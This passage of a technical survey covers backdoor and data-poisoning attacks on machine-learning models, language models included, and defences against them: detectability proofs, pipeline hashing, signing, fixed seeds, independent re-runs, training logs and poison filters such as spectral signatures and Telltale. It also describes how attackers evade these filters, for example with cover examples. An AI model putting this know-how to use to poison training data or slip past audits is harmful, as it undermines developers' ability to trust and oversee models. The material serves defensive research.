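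Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender has labelled triggers, which might come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave or from an investigation after an incident. A developer with no reason to suspect a backdoor may have done neither. In the gibberish attack by Davies and Gal's team, the 250 poisoned documents in the developer's own dataset contain examples of the trigger, but a developer who could pick them out would just delete them.

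The theorem covers only rebuilding the rule. Detecting that a model has a backdoor, finding a single working trigger and removing the unwanted behaviour are different tasks.

Some poisoning attacks fall outside this setting because their inputs also carry information about the rule. In gradient matching, the labels are correct and the altered inputs carry the information about the trigger. Narcissus also breaks the requirement that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, because its trigger is stronger at test time. Neither attack is necessarily hard to reverse. Kaneko reports that no known poisoning attack has used inputs that carry information about its rule to make that rule cryptographically hard to recover.

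| How the backdoor enters | What the proofs establish | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | A defender can rebuild any rule that the attack can install | The defender has as many labelled observations as the attacker used |
| Inputs altered to suit the rule | Kaneko's theorem doesn't apply | None |
| Random numbers that set a model's features | No feasible test can find the backdoor, even with the weights and data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
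| Direct changes to finished weights | No feasible test can tell the model from a clean one with similar noise | Sparse PCA is hard |

Preparation code also uses random numbers to shuffle examples and to crop or blend pictures. The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues concern random weights inside the model, so they don't show that an attacker could tamper undetectably with shuffling, cropping or blending. Kaneko's theorem doesn't guarantee protection against such tampering, because it applies only when the random numbers are independent of the trigger rule.

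The ordering attack of Shumailov and colleagues and the AugMix attack of Rance and colleagues both make supposedly random choices depend on the backdoor. Experiments support both attacks, but neither has a guarantee of undetectability like the one for Fourier features. An auditor still needs to know who supplied the data and who controlled the random numbers in the preparation code.

### Whether a model has room for a backdoor

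A model can learn a backdoor only if it can fit the false labels without getting ordinary data wrong. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), Manoj and Blum worked out when this is possible for binary classifiers. They assume that the attacker adds a patch to examples from one class and labels them as the other, and that the learner finds a classifier that fits the whole training set whenever one exists.

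Memorisation capacity is the number of separate groups of unusual inputs that a classifier could label in any way while still classifying ordinary data correctly. The groups that matter for a backdoor are those an attacker can reach by patching ordinary inputs. Some patch will work if the capacity for such groups is at least one, but no backdoor of this kind can succeed if it is zero.

Suppose a linear classifier takes pictures made of 3,072 numbers, but the real pictures vary in only 1,000 independent directions. If the two classes are clearly separated and the attacker can add any pattern, the memorisation capacity is at least 3,072 − 1,000 = 2,072. In another example with linear classifiers, the capacity is zero because the data fill a solid region of the input space, leaving no unused direction for a trigger.

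A more flexible classifier can have spare capacity even when the data cover every possible region. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true label switches twice, but the model allows ten switches. The other eight are enough to mislabel four intervals, each of which needs one switch at its start and one at its end. These intervals can be so small that ordinary data almost never fall in them.

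The number of poisoned examples in the theorem depends on the complexity of the classifier and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the amount of clean data. This is consistent with the near-constant counts that Davies and Gal's team later found in language models, but doesn't fully explain them, because the theorem assumes a learner that fits its training data perfectly.

Manoj and Blum also prove that filtering out poisoned examples is nearly equivalent to learning a classifier that resists every patch the attacker might use. With a good enough filter, a developer can learn such a classifier when up to a third of the training set is poisoned. Conversely, a developer can use a robust learning method to build a filter when up to a sixth of the training set is poisoned, if the method can withstand twice the poisoned share.

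A classifier that ignores the patch will disagree with the false labels on poisoned examples, so the developer can use those disagreements to decide which examples to discard. Once enough of the poison is gone, the developer can train on the remaining examples with every possible patch applied to them and get a classifier that resists those patches. Under these conditions, a developer who hopes to avoid filtering by using a clever training method still has to solve much the same problem.

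The equivalence holds only if the defender knows the full range of possible patches, such as all changes below a certain size. With limited computation, it also requires an efficient way to train against the worst of those patches. Such a method exists for some linear classifiers, but the theory doesn't automatically extend to deep networks.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An auditor may find it easier to judge a particular input than to judge a model with no input to go on. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

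1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f, which gives each input one of two labels.
2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or the backdoored function and the trigger, and has to say which.

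A class of functions is defendable if the defender can win almost every time. The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who chose it could hide the backdoor too easily.

A defender with unlimited computation can win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of labels.

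The winning method needs no clean labels. The defender runs the suspect function on a random sample of inputs, uses the outputs to predict the function's output on the input being checked, and repeats this with new samples. If most of the predictions differ from the function's actual output, the defender concludes that the input is a trigger. The samples have to be small enough that they usually include none of the other inputs affected by the backdoor.

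Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. Samples of about 200,000 inputs will miss all the affected ones at least four times in five, and the proof limits the defender's chance of losing to about 1.5%. If the backdoor affects one input in 10,000, the samples can contain only about 2,000 inputs to miss it as often. The proof's limit then rises above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Rare backdoors are therefore easier to defend against in this game, although they are harder to find by testing random inputs. For a large neural network, whose VC dimension grows with its number of weights, the guarantee would cover only extremely rare backdoors.

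The general method takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that any class that is feasible to learn is also feasible to defend. Defence is sometimes easier than learning, as it is for decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and only about one random input in a million reaches a given answer that is 20 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs will almost always be at the end of a long path, so the defender only has to count the questions on each input's path.

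Defence is much harder for general circuits of polynomial size, a class broad enough to include any efficient computation. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no feasible defender can do noticeably better than guessing. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. An attacker can use it to hide a wrong answer for one input in the scrambled program.

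That attacker writes the backdoored function directly, whereas someone who only poisons labels has to accept whatever function training produces. As Kaneko points out, every rule a label poisoner can install is feasible to learn, so they can't use this result.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

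Suppose the true answers lie on a straight line, and an attacker has corrupted the model's answer at x = 10. The defender can query the model at two random points instead. If it returns 7 at x = 2 and 13 at x = 4, the line rises by 3 for each unit of x, so the answer at x = 10 should be 31. The defender repeats this with other random points and takes the median of the predictions, so a few corrupted answers do no damage. To defeat the method, the attacker would have to corrupt so many answers that an ordinary accuracy test would reveal the corruption.

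In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's answers. That works only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. It also fails if the attacker corrupts the answers for every input near the target. The 2024 method avoids this by using points from the whole range of the data.

The method's main drawback is that small errors grow when the defender extends the line. If each input consists of n numbers, the basic version can multiply errors by an amount proportional to n. A better version for data with harmless random noise reduces the growth to n^0.9, which for 1,000 numbers is about 500 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Errors grow much more for curves, and the corresponding factor for a quadratic relationship with 100 input numbers is about 160,000.

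Goldwasser and colleagues also require a useful method to take significantly less work than training a replacement, since a defender with enough clean data could always discard the suspect model and start again. Their basic method for straight-line relationships needs no new training data, and the number of queries doesn't increase with n, whereas learning the relationship from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. Correcting one answer at a time can also take much less work than producing an entire clean model, though the researchers do produce one for some other simple functions, including shallow decision trees.

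These guarantees require the true answers to be close to a known type of simple function, and nobody knows of one for recognising stop signs in photos. The defender also needs trustworthy labelled examples to check that the suspect model is accurate on average. Checking that it is wrong no more than 1% of the time takes on the order of 10,000 examples. If these come from the same tampered pipeline as the training data, the defender can't rely on the result.

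## Securing and re-running the preparation

A developer who suspects tampering in a pipeline can't rely on any of its output, including the examples for testing the model. To help prevent or reveal tampering, the developer can freeze and hash the source data, sign the output of each stage, restrict write access, pin the code, fix the random numbers, record normal running time and memory use, and then repeat the preparation on an independent machine. The repeat run depends on the controls over data, code and random numbers, because two machines can produce identical output only if all three match.

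### Freezing and hashing the source data

After freezing a copy of the data, the developer computes a hash of every file. Recomputing the hashes later will reveal any change. If the publisher also released hashes, the developer can check each file on download and catch pictures that someone swapped after taking over an expired domain. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (2025) describes this as a basic integrity check for data from the web.

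NSA's *AI Data Security*, the joint guidance that CISA announced in May 2025, is stricter and recommends discarding every file that fails the check. This could mean losing many pictures from an old list of web addresses, because many will have changed for ordinary reasons, as Carlini and colleagues found.

The hashing itself takes little time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion weights. At four bytes per weight, that is about 250 MB per second. At that speed, hashing the 193 GB of uncompressed ImageNet photos would take about 13 minutes.

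A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since somebody hashed it. If an attacker edits a Wikipedia page just before the snapshot, the snapshot will contain the edit and still match its hash. Web crawls are even harder to secure because, as the NSA points out, they have no original version for anyone to attach a hash to.

Freezing also doesn't work for data that a company generates during training. Forethought suggests that an attacker with access to a half-trained model might use its weights to create ordinary-looking data that pushes it towards a backdoor. The note proposes adding such data only if the company has tracked and vetted where it came from.

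A frozen copy of the data can be useful later even if it contains poison. Investigators need it for "poison forensics", which NIST describes as tracing an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples responsible.

### Signing the output of each stage

An attacker who can replace a file can often replace the list of hashes stored beside it. A digital signature on the list prevents this, unless the attacker also has the signing key. The NSA recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign their revision.

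Signed records can also link the stages. The table shows records for the face-counting pipeline described earlier, with made-up hashes shortened to four characters.

| Stage | Input | Code | Seed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop and label | a41f | 7c02 | None | 93be |
| Resize | 93be | 2d9a | None | 1d70 |
| Select and batch | 1d70 | e815 | 4402 | 58aa |

If someone changes a label after the cropping stage, the resizing stage will receive data whose hash isn't 93be. But if someone changes the cropping code so that it writes the false label, the cropping stage will sign the poisoned output and the data hashes will match at every link. The only evidence will be that the code's hash is no longer 7c02.

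Tools for signing finished files already exist. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. One signed list of hashes can cover a model's weights, settings, tokenizer and datasets. In June 2025, fields for the sources of the training data were still being planned. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, two sites that distribute models, use the standard.

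An attacker who steals a signing key can sign anything with it. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, describes a way to limit this risk for models. The training program gets a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model, and a log records the signature. An insider who signed a different model in the company's name would leave a log entry that others could find. Sigstore lists datasets and records of the training workflow as later steps.

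Gan and Ghodsi's system checks a signed dataset as it loads onto the graphics processor. It hashes each example and adds the hashes together, wrapping round to zero when the total reaches a fixed limit. Suppose three pictures have the hashes 5, 9 and 4, and the limit is 16. The sum is 18, which wraps round to 2, whatever order the pictures are in. The system can therefore check a shuffled dataset without sorting it first. It did so up to 180 times faster than a version that ran on an ordinary processor.

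This check can't detect an attack that only reorders the examples, because order doesn't affect the total. It should detect Shumailov and colleagues' batch replacement, since repeated and missing pictures change the total. But the total is complete only after a full pass through the data, when the model may already have trained on all of it. The program hashes the pictures before it crops or resizes them, so it misses anything that goes wrong in those steps. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the people who sign and check the data are honest. They measured the system's speed but didn't test whether it stops backdoors.

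Augmentation usually happens in memory, so it leaves no file to sign. NSA recommends storing a new entry whenever someone resizes, crops or flips a picture, but only if the change is permanent. Storing every augmented version of ImageNet for 90 epochs would take about 17 TB uncompressed. A developer could instead store a 32-byte hash of each batch. With 256 pictures per batch, that comes to about 450,000 hashes, or 14 MB. An auditor could then repeat the augmentation and check whether the hashes match, although the hashes alone don't reveal what was in the batches.

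### Restricting write access and pinning the code

Signatures help little if one person can change the data, the code and the log. A developer can give these permissions to different people and require a second person to approve each change. The NSA recommends an append-only record of changes, so that no one person can alter the data without leaving a trace. Gan and Ghodsi cite an insider attack at ByteDance, where an intern sabotaged the company's internal models.

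The main drawback of requiring a second person to approve changes is delay, since even correcting a wrong label takes two people. The requirement fails if an attacker controls both accounts, or if the second person approves changes without reading them. It also doesn't stop poisoned data from an approved source.

Pinning the code means recording the hash of every program and library and refusing to run any other version. This prevents an update from silently replacing an augmentation routine with a tampered one. Settings and model files must be pinned too, because Rance and colleagues hid one of their attacks in a generator's weights, and an image-scaling attack depends on which scaler the pipeline uses.

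A developer who pins a library no longer gets its security fixes automatically, so somebody has to review each new version and decide when to adopt it. If the pinned version is already malicious, pinning keeps it in place. Pinned code can also download new instructions or images while it runs, unless the developer cuts off its network access.

The person who runs the machine might still run something other than the pinned code, but hardware attestation can reveal this. A special part of the processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the result with a key that the machine's administrator can't read. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) combine trusted hardware with transparency logs to record how a model was made, and try a prototype on two example pipelines. The NSA also recommends secure enclaves, protected areas where a processor can handle data without interference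 from the rest of the machine.

Attestation proves which program ran but not that the program is safe, so an enclave will run a malicious library if its hash is on the approved list. The extra running time depends on the hardware and how much data passes through the enclave, so developers have to measure it on their own pipelines.

### Fixing the random numbers

Anyone who has the seed and the code of the random number generator can recalculate every random choice the preparation should have made. This exposes the ordering and AugMix attacks, in which tampered code makes choices that only look random.

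The same check is useful during training. NIST describes an attack on dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network at each training step. An attacker who controls which parts are switched off can make the model worse at recognising particular classes. The attack depends on the same kind of false randomness, though it doesn't plant a trigger.

An attacker who can choose only the seed could try several and keep the most useful one, but would have far less control than one who can tamper with the code. An attacker who tampers with the code to pick the best of 300 candidates for each of ten batches is in effect choosing from 300^10 sequences (about 6 × 10^24), while choosing the seed gives only one sequence per seed tried.

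A developer can remove even that choice by deriving the seed publicly. They first publish hashes of the frozen data and code, then combine them with a number that nobody could have known at the time, such as the result of a later lottery draw. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) includes a related method in which a trainer commits to a random seed in a way that others can verify.

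Most of the effort is in the programming. When several processes prepare pictures at once and share a random number generator, whichever finishes first takes the next number, so two runs can differ even without tampering. The developer can avoid this by giving each picture its own seed, computed from the main seed, the picture's identifier and the epoch. The control fails if nobody recalculates the numbers, or if the generator's code is malicious.

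### Recording normal time and memory use

For each stage, the developer records the running time, peak memory and network traffic of a normal run, along with the hashes of the code that produced them. This takes very little work and can expose tampered code that runs an extra model, but not code that only stamps a small patch on pictures. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov doubt that many users have a baseline stable enough to detect even the extra model.

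The baseline running time has to include the time added by other security controls. The system for logging training in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) increases running time by up to 19%, more than the 13.8% that Li and colleagues measured for their malicious model code. If a developer turns on logging without recording a new baseline, the extra running time from an attack that starts at the same time could be mistaken for the logging's.

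### Repeating the run on another machine

For an independent re-run, someone outside the original team installs the pinned code on a new machine and runs it on the frozen data with the same seeds. They then compare the hash of each output with the original hash. Any mismatch means that at least one machine did something other than run the stated code on the stated data.

If tampered code poisons the original run but behaves normally on the auditor's machine, the two sets of outputs will differ. The hashes will match only if both runs are poisoned in exactly the same way, which happens when both machines use the same malicious library or when the source data was already poisoned. In those cases, the match confirms only that the preparation produces the same poisoned output each time.

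The auditor can reduce this risk by using a different operating system, a different supplier's processor or a different image library. But the more the two machines differ, the less likely they are to produce identical outputs, even when nothing is wrong. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and even a difference this small changes the hash.

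Rounding each pixel to a whole brightness level before hashing removes most of these differences. A few remain, because 179.4999 rounds to 179 and 179.5001 rounds to 180. The auditor can compare the pixels of pictures whose hashes don't match and accept differences of one level out of 255. The faint Blend trigger changes some pixels by about 48 levels, so it would still exceed that tolerance, but an attacker who knew the tolerance could try to design a trigger within it.

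### How much to repeat

Repeating only a random sample takes less computation. If a share p of the outputs has been altered and the auditor repeats n of them, the chance of finding at least one altered output is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3 / p. The table shows the results for several cases. These figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that the auditor will notice any altered output in the sample.

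| Size of dataset | Altered outputs | Outputs to repeat for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100,000 (0.1%) | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 250 | 1.2 million |
| 1 billion | 250 | 12 million |
| 100 million | 10 | 26 million |
| 100 million | 1 | 95 million |

A sample of 3,000 outputs will probably include an altered one if the attacker has altered 0.1% of the data. If the attacker has altered only 250 outputs out of 100 million, the same sample has less than a 1% chance of including one. In Davies and Gal's pretraining tests, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a small number of poisoned documents becomes harder to find by sampling as datasets grow.

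To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 250 altered outputs, the auditor has to repeat a random sample of about 1.2% of the dataset, however large it is. The saving from sampling can be small in absolute terms. Suppose the dataset has 100 million outputs, each taking 36 milliseconds of processor time at 5 cents an hour. Repeating them all takes 1,000 hours and costs $50, while repeating 1.2 million takes 12 hours and costs 60 cents. For the extra $49.40, the auditor finds all 250 altered outputs instead of about three and eliminates the 5% chance of missing the attack.

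A full re-run also protects against attackers who need fewer poisoned examples. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into a language model with two to nine poisoned examples. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of nine, an auditor would have to recompute 28% of the outputs. Auditors can't check duplicate removal, shuffling or condensing by sampling, because these steps depend on the whole dataset.

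Sampling is more reasonable when each output takes a lot of computation, for example when a large model writes a caption for every picture. The auditor should choose the sample only after the developer has handed over the hashes of all the outputs, because an attacker who knew the sample in advance could avoid tampering with those items.

### Checking that the model trained on the prepared data

A successful re-run of the preparation doesn't show that the developer trained the model on the data the auditor checked. Verifying the training isn't enough on its own either. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls it "hollow" without credible claims about the data.

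In Liu and Sharma's system, the training program writes a signed log entry for each step, with a hash of the batch and fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. The fingerprint taken after each update must match the one taken before the next, which makes it hard to insert an extra step between them. The system also replays a random 1% of the steps to check that the stated batch produces the stated change. In a test with a model of 2.02 billion weights on two graphics processors, this increased running time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

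The researchers tested it by replacing, adding and removing training sequences. It almost always detected the changes at amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning. The researchers didn't plant a working backdoor, and they spread the changes evenly through the training run.

An attacker might not spread them evenly. If 250 poisoned documents affect 250 different steps, replaying 1% of the steps has a 92% chance of including at least one. In one of their tests, Davies and Gal's team planted a language-switching backdoor with about four batches that contained nothing but poisoned examples. Replaying 1% of the steps would include one of those four only 4% of the time, and a 95% chance would require replaying about 53%. (This is arithmetic, and it assumes that nothing except the replay would reveal the change.)

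The version Liu and Sharma built also relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and they assume the trainer can't alter or imitate this program. Their version covers only training, so if the preparation code has already poisoned a batch, the log will correctly record that the model trained on that batch.

An earlier method, from Choi and colleagues in 2023, looks for signs that a model has briefly memorised the data it has just seen. It caught a wide variety of attempts to misreport training, but Liu and Sharma found that it couldn't reliably detect added data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the trainer has to show the verifier the data, weights and code, and that the method doesn't work if some of the data are unknown before training starts.

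A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer prove that they followed the stated procedure without revealing the data or the weights. Liu and Sharma consider most such systems too slow for large models. One system they cite takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, and the largest model Liu and Sharma tested is about 200 times larger.

Similar proofs exist for parts of preparation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes VerITAS, which proves that someone cropped or resized a signed photo only in permitted ways. This could show that nobody added a trigger patch during resizing. It wouldn't expose an image-scaling attack if the attacker altered the large photo before it was signed, because the hidden picture appears when that photo is resized correctly.

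### Official guidance and the evidence for it

The NSA's guidance covers hashing, signing, access control and enclaves. It recommends that developers check the signed database before every training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. It gives no instructions for pinning code, fixing seeds, recording resource baselines or repeating the preparation.

In May 2025, NSA recommended adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Davies and Gal's team reported that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, which suggests that adding clean data would do little good.

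NIST recommends access controls and records of where data came from, but is cautious about defending against attackers who control the source code. Methods for proving that a program is correct might help, although the randomness in machine learning makes them harder to apply. NIST calls designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem".

NSA and NIST recommend these controls without reporting tests of them against backdoors. Gan and Ghodsi tested only speed, while Liu and Sharma tested altered training data but not a working backdoor. The case for public seeds and independent re-runs comes from how the attacks work. For example, a public seed will almost never produce the batch that an attacker would choose to suit a backdoor.

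A developer can test the controls on their own pipeline by asking a colleague to change ten labels in a copy of the data, alter one line of the augmentation code and replace one batch, without telling the auditor where. If the auditor finds only the changed labels, the developer knows that the code and batch checks need improving.

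## Filtering the data and choosing a training setup that resists poison

Hashing, signing and re-running the preparation do not remove poison that was already in the source data when the developer froze it. A developer who suspects such poison can try to filter it out, choose training settings that make a model less likely to learn from a few odd examples, or train many models and combine their predictions by vote.

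### Spectral filtering

A model that has learned a backdoor can help to find the poison that taught it. The trigger is strong evidence for the attacker's chosen class, so the model's internal features exaggerate it, and poisoned pictures that look ordinary as pixels can stand apart as features. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a filter:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset, poison included.
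2. Take all the examples with one label and record their features from a late layer of the model.
3. Subtract the average of those features from each example's features.
4. Compute the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. Use it to find the top direction, along which the examples are most spread out.
5. Measure how far each example lies from the average along that direction and square the distance. This is the example's outlier score.
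6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the developer thinks there could be.
7. Do the same for every other label, then retrain from scratch on what is left.

Suppose one label has ten examples and the model computes two features. Eight examples are clean, with two each at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two poisoned examples are at (0, 10). The average is (0, 2). The first feature has a variance of 0.4 and the second has a variance of 16.4, so the direction of greatest variance is the second feature. Each poisoned example scores (10 − 2)² = 64, while the clean ones score 1, 4 or 9. A developer who expects two poisoned examples removes the three with the highest scores, which are the two poisoned examples and one clean one.

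Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures, each with a small mark, to a class of 5,000. Their main results cover eight attacks with 250 poisoned pictures each, and the filter removed all 250 in four of them. In the worst case it missed 57, but the retrained model gave the attacker's answer for only 2.0% of triggered pictures, compared with 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. Missing 57 would be more serious with a trigger that needs far fewer pictures to work, as the *BadNets* patch did in Lukas and Kerschbaum's tests.

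The filter removes examples from every class because the developer doesn't know which one the attacker chose. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 pictures from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of those 3,750 pictures are clean, which is about 7% of the dataset. Accuracy hardly changed in the tests. However, the developer has to guess the limit, and a guess that is too low leaves poison in the data.

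The method also becomes less reliable with less poison. Tran and colleagues prove that it works if the squared distance between the clean and poisoned averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. The averages must therefore be about 11σ apart at 5% poisoning and about 35σ apart at 0.5%. The filter can still succeed at shorter distances, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

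### SPECTRE

Clean pictures may vary so much in something harmless, such as background brightness, that it determines the top direction. Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of the examples are poisoned and lie 6 units away in the second direction. The variance is 100 in the first direction and only about 2.7 in the second, so the filter uses the first direction, which doesn't separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

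*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by whitening the features, or rescaling them so that clean data would vary equally in every direction. In the example, the variances become 1 and 2.7, so the poison now determines the direction of greatest variance. The developer doesn't know which examples are clean, so SPECTRE estimates the average and covariance of the clean data with robust statistics, which a minority of extreme values can't shift far.

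If the developer rescaled by ordinary estimates of the variances, taken from the mixed data, the values of 100 and 2.7 would both become 1 and neither direction would stand out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a mathematical case in which filtering after such a rescaling does not reduce the share of poison.

Both methods are now mainly of historical interest as defences against a capable attacker. Liu and colleagues found that SPECTRE could not separate clean from poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 under DoorPing, their attack on condensation. An attacker can also add cover examples, which carry the trigger but keep their true labels. These teach the model that the trigger alone doesn't determine the label, so the poisoned features move closer to the clean ones. Adap-Blend, one of the adaptive attacks that Tajalli and colleagues measured,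 uses cover examples and has evaded both filters.

Researchers still build on spectral scores. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses them in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

### Following each example through training

Some earlier defences assumed that a model learns poisoned examples faster than clean ones, giving them lower loss early in training. Gao, Peng and colleagues found that this is often wrong in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (2025). Poisoned examples had higher loss than normal under Narcissus, a clean-label attack, and often under backdoors that work only on pictures from one class. Their filter, Telltale, therefore tracks how each example's loss changes during training instead of whether it is high or low.

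The developer trains a model normally and records the loss on every example after each epoch. Telltale discards the losses recorded before the model has mostly finished learning. In a 120-epoch test with the *BadNets* patch, it kept the losses from epoch 93 onwards. A small neural network then compresses each example's remaining losses into a shorter series, and a Fourier transform separates that series into fast and slow fluctuations.

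The Fourier transform helps Telltale distinguish between examples that have the same average loss. An example whose losses are 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3 has the same average as one whose loss is always 0.2, but only the first fluctuates in a pattern that repeats every two epochs. When Gao and colleagues left out the transform, the share of clean pictures that Telltale wrongly flagged rose to 40%.

In the last step, an algorithm groups examples that fluctuate in similar ways and flags those outside the main group. The number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance. An alternative that always makes two groups flagged 51% of a clean dataset, because it splits the data even when no examples are poisoned.

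The table shows results on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Poisoned pictures | Poison caught | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 500 | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 2,500 | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 25 | 96% | 0.61% |
| Adap-Blend (with cover examples) | 150 | 95.33% | 1.97% |
| None | 0 | Not applicable | 1.24% |

According to the paper's abstract, Telltale detected at least 95.52% of the poison with at most 0.61% false alarms in all evaluations. The last two rows of the table contradict this, as does a test on spoken digits in which it caught 94.65% of the poison. Telltale still did much better than two recent filters, ASSET and CT, which also need a set of known clean data. ASSET flagged 37% of the clean dataset. CT flagged 6.59% of it and caught only 12% of the Narcissus pictures.

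A developer can't tell from the number of flagged pictures whether a dataset is poisoned. In the Narcissus test, Telltale flagged about 24 poisoned pictures and 305 clean ones, 329 in total. By the same arithmetic, it flagged about 620 in the dataset with no poison.

The false alarms also tend to be pictures that the model gets wrong. In the WaNet test, the model misclassified 61 of the 104 clean pictures that Telltale flagged. Discarding flagged examples may therefore remove unusual pictures that matter most for learning rare cases.

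Telltale needs a complete training run before the real one, with many loss readings per example after learning has levelled off. That suits image classifiers, which train on the same pictures many times. A large language model may read most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, so a developer would have to save copies of the model during training and run every document through each copy. Gao and colleagues tested Telltale on text, but only with small classifiers for film reviews and questions.

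They also didn't test an attacker trying to evade Telltale specifically. Adap-Blend disguises poisoned examples in the model's features, but not in their losses. Someone who knew about the filter could train a surrogate model and keep only the poisoned examples whose losses fluctuate like those of clean ones.

*PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) also follows examples through training, but records how each one changes the model's weights. It targets clean-label backdoors.

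### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

A low false-alarm rate can still produce a great many false alarms, because almost all the data are clean. Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter that flags 1% of clean documents. This is arithmetic, not a measurement:

99,999,750 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000,000 clean documents flagged

Even if the filter catches all 250 poisoned documents, only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned. At 30 seconds per document, a person would need about 8,300 hours to check them all, or roughly four years of full-time work. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.00025%, far below any rate that Gao and colleagues report.

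How accurate the filter must be depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Deleting a million documents out of 100 million loses 1% of the data, which probably does little harm if the deleted documents are typical, but more if they include most of the text in a rare language. A developer who wants to prove that an attack took place, or to ban the contributor responsible, needs a far more accurate filter.

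Running a second filter on the flagged documents could reduce the number to check. If it also had a 1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, about 10,000 clean documents would remain, which would take about 83 hours to check. But two filters that both pick out unusual examples will often flag the same clean documents. The second filter would also miss some of the poison that the first one caught. If each filter caught 95% of the poison and their misses were independent, together they would catch only about 90%.

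### Filters for a language model's training data

Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested how well simple filters work on data for further training of a language model. Their 2025 preprint, *Insider Training*, came from LASR Labs, a London research programme, and had not been peer-reviewed. The attacker is an insider who wants the model to favour either turkeys (the bird) or the United Kingdom, while the training appears only to make its answers shorter. The attack has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor, but the defender faces a similar problem in not knowing what the attacker wants.

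They tried three filters on data for Gemma-3-12B:

- A language model, GPT-5-mini, reads the whole dataset for suspicious themes and then checks each example against them.
- A word-frequency filter flags examples containing words that are unusually common compared with a clean reference dataset.
- A semantic filter converts each example into numbers that represent its meaning, and flags those that resemble other examples in the suspect dataset more than anything in the reference.

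In one attack, a grading program rewards the model for praising the target, and the insider adds prompts that invite such praise. The table gives the share of poisoned prompts that each filter caught, followed by the share of clean prompts it flagged.

| Poison among 500 prompts | Language model | Word frequency | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, about turkeys | 19%, 0% | 32%, 1% | 68%, 1% |
| 25%, about the UK, specially written | 7%, 3% | 11%, 1% | 6%, 0% |
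| 50%, about the UK, from an existing dataset | 23%, 16% | 6%, 3% | 11%, 0% |

The filters were less effective against poison about the UK than against poison about turkeys. One likely reason is that the UK appears in 2.2% of the ordinary prompts and turkeys in only 0.1%, so an attacker who chooses a common subject can hide the poison among more ordinary prompts that mention it.

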